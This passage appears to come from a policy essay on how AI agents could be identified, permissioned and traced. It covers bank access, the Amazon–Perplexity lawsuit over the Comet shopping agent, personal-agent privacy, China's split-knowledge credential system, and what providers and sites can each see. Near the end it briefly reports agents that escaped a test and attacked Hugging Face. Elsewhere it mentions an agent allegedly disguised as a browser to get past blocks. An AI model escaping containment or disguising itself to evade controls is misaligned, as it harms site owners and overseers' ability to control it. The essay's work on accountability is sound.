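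Sacks has the stronger argument, because a ban encourages customers to keep sharing their bank passwords, which is the riskiest method. Muse can reach bank accounts through Plaid, a service that shares financial data. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) explains that users either give Plaid their bank login or approve its access through the bank's own portal. An agent with the password can do anything the customer can, and the customer can stop it only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other service that uses it. With portal access, the bank can give each agent separate permission to see certain accounts and can cancel one agent's permission without affecting the others.

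Mills reports that most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it, and they have long offered it to budgeting programs such as Quicken. Read-only access stops an agent from moving money but doesn't protect privacy, since a year of statements can reveal a customer's illnesses, donations and affairs. Someone who stole read-only credentials for 10,000 customers couldn't empty their accounts but could blackmail some of the customers.

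Banks can also set different rules for different actions. In SEON's example, a bank lets an agent check a balance without bothering the customer, but asks for proof of identity if the agent attempts an unusually large withdrawal. With OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, introduced in December 2026, users approve every purchase, The Paypers reports. That works for somebody who buys a few things a week, but a business whose fleet places 1,000 orders a day would need someone to approve two a minute for over eight hours, and that person would soon stop reading the orders. A daily spending limit and a list of approved sellers would protect the business better.

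### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon has taken the AI company Perplexity to court over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, then brought it back and disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

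Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that it had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a federal judge barred Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon's site while the case continued. *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, says the judge thought continued access could be illegal once a site had prohibited agents, even if the user had given the agent permission.

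The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on August 4 and based its decision on where the requests came from. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* The user's own browser then contacts Amazon. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court reasoned that the hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that the user was the person who accessed Amazon's computers because the assistant is a tool.

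The ruling may protect large fleets less than it seems to. Many agents run in browsers on a provider's machines, so the provider's servers contact the site directly, and a court could treat that differently. The ruling also concerns what counts as hacking and doesn't oblige Amazon to serve agents. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon blocked Muse from its store in September.

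No court has yet finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law. On September 10, the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on December 1 a judge dismissed parts of this complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

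Both companies have commercial motives. Amazon says Comet is a security risk, and a shop has reason to worry about unfamiliar software in its customers' accounts. But Amazon also sells advertising and steers shoppers towards its own Alexa assistant. Perplexity complained that Amazon wants to block agents because they "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The Ninth Circuit thought a ban "would impair consumer choice", MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reported.

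The dispute shows why developers may not want their agents to carry identifiers. If Amazon blocks agents that identify themselves while disguised ones get through, customers will choose the disguised ones. More developers would identify their agents if sites promised something in return, such as faster access or permission to do everything a logged-in customer can. A law could also require agents to identify themselves and forbid large shops from refusing an agent merely because a competitor made it. Shops could still refuse an agent that was testing stolen cards.

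### Identifiers for personal agents

Many people will soon have an agent that books their doctor's appointments, buys their train tickets and arranges their evenings. If each agent needs an identifier, and an official body has to examine its instructions and memory before issuing one, that body will know where people go, whom they meet and what health problems they have. Companies already hold much of this information, but it is spread among them. An authoritarian government that controlled the official body could search all of it together.

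Critics who make this objection would require strict identifiers only for agents that work for businesses and governments. An airline or a ministry has much more power than the person dealing with it, and we already accept inspections of companies that we wouldn't accept in our homes. Personal agents would carry at most a username and perhaps the name of the model, and the police would need a court order to find out who was behind them. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that visibility into business uses may matter more than visibility into personal ones.

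A rule that exempts personal agents from business identifiers has a problem, since one person can now run a fleet. The man behind BOSSAI and the French-speaking hacktivist who attacked political parties both worked alone, and each could have called his agents personal. But neither would have applied for a business identifier under any rule, so the exemption would have made little difference to them.

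It would be better to require an identifier based on what the agent is trying to do. A bank could demand one before an agent moves $5,000, and a laboratory supplier could demand one before it sells an agent dangerous chemicals, whoever owns the agent. An agent wouldn't need one to read a train timetable. This rule would keep most of what people do with agents private and still apply to a lone operator with 1,000 agents.

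The company that runs a personal agent may learn a lot about its user even without an official identifier. In November 2026, Perplexity's users sued the company, alleging that its Comet browser sent it the full address of every page they visited, even when they had switched off access to their browsing history and never opened the assistant. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* notes that such addresses can contain search terms and account numbers. The allegation is unproven, but if it is true, a rule about identifiers would not prevent this larger leak of personal data.

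### China's two halves of an identity

A Chinese system tries to make agents traceable without telling any single organisation who owns them. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which it calls split-knowledge binding, and gives the third quarter of 2026 as its public launch date. It works as follows for an individual.

1. The person proves their identity once, with a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a separate government institution, a reference number and no name.
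2. The person registers each agent with the Center, which issues a credential confirming that a verified person stands behind the agent.
3. When a site demands proof, the agent uses the credential to provide it. The site learns that the owner is verified, but not who the owner is, and keeps a record.
4. If the agent defrauds somebody, a legal authority can take the site's record to the Center and order it to hand over the reference number.
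5. The authority then orders the ministry to turn the number into a name.

The ministry holds people's identities and the Center holds records of their agents, so neither can link a person to an agent on its own. The sites never see the reference number that connects the two. A thief would need data from both institutions to identify the person behind an agent, and companies couldn't sell people's names because they would never receive them.

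This answers the objection about companies, leaks and curious officials, but not the one about an authoritarian state. He and colleagues concede that the Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both institutions, and that no technical barrier would stop an improper request. The Ministry of Public Security also runs the police, so investigators may have to look outside their own ministry only for the Center's half. The system never notifies the person of the trace. Each institution may log its own step, but nobody can currently combine the two logs, which makes systematic abuse hard to detect.

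Their own test rules out this kind of system wherever courts can't restrain the authority that does the tracing, but they decline to say whether China passes that test. Some of them work for institutions that built or run the system, and outsiders can't reproduce it to check their description.

Registration is voluntary under current Chinese law. That will matter less if most banks and shops start requiring the credential, because agents without it could do very little.

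All of a person's agents share one reference number at the Center, so the Center can revoke a whole fleet's credentials together, and sites that check credentials will reject the agents from the next request onwards. This works even if the agents run on downloaded models. But He and colleagues have not settled which agencies may request a revocation or how the owner could appeal. The shared number also lets the Center build a profile of everything registered to one person. The profile doesn't include the person's name, but a single order would be enough to reveal it.

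A criminal could pay somebody else to pass the identity check. Because the check happens once per person, not once per agent, a hypothetical $20 payment would cover a fleet of 1,000 agents. Sites can't tell that 1,000 separately registered agents have the same owner. To find the owner, a victim has to persuade the authorities to start a trace.

A country with independent courts could improve on this by cryptographically splitting the power to identify people, so that, for example, a court, a privacy regulator and a lawyers' association would all have to take part before anyone learned a name. He and colleagues accept that such a scheme resists abuse better, but object that the state would in practice appoint the participants. That objection is fair for China, but less convincing where lawyers choose their own representatives and regularly take the government to court.

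### What the site knows and the provider doesn't

A site's owner and a provider can each see things that the other can't.

| Question | Provider | Site's owner |
|---|---|---|
| What did the operator ask for? | Can read the instructions, if it keeps them, though they may be lies | Can't see them |
| What did the agent do? | Sees the proposed action and whatever result the scaffolding reports | Can see the visit itself |
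| Did the site's owner allow it? | Has only the operator's word unless it asks | Knows |
| How large is the fleet? | Can try to count the agents on its own models | Can see only the agents that visit |
| What can it stop? | Everything the fleet does with its models | Only what happens on the site |

Honest penetration testers have had a lot of trouble over whether a site's owner gave permission, but the owner is their client and can answer that immediately. If the testers' agents carried an identifier, the client could let them in and refuse other agents. An operator may fool the provider by telling the model that a hospital's network is only a practice one, but the hospital will know that it's real.

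Individual sites can miss a large fleet because each one sees only the agents that visit it. Suppose an operator has 100,000 stolen passwords and tries 20 at each of 5,000 shops. Twenty failed logins in a day would not be unusual for a shop. A provider that watched the agents' actions would see 100,000 attempts from one customer, or 50,000 if the operator split the attempts evenly between two providers.

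Identifiers could help the provider and the shops combine what they know. The provider could give the operator a different code at each shop, so that the shops couldn't pool their records to track ordinary customers from shop to shop. Even if only 50 of the 5,000 shops complained, the provider could match their 50 codes to the same account and investigate it. The provider already knows who its customer is, so no one else would have to learn the name. For a downloaded model, a registry like the State Information Center would have to do the matching, with all the risks described above.

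None of this works on a server that doesn't check identifiers. An intruder who can log in with a default password, as BOSSAI's agents did, has no reason to present an identifier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test, so they would probably have bypassed any software that OpenAI used to sign its agents' requests. If their requests had carried a signature, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it noticed them, instead of waiting for OpenAI to recognise its own agents.
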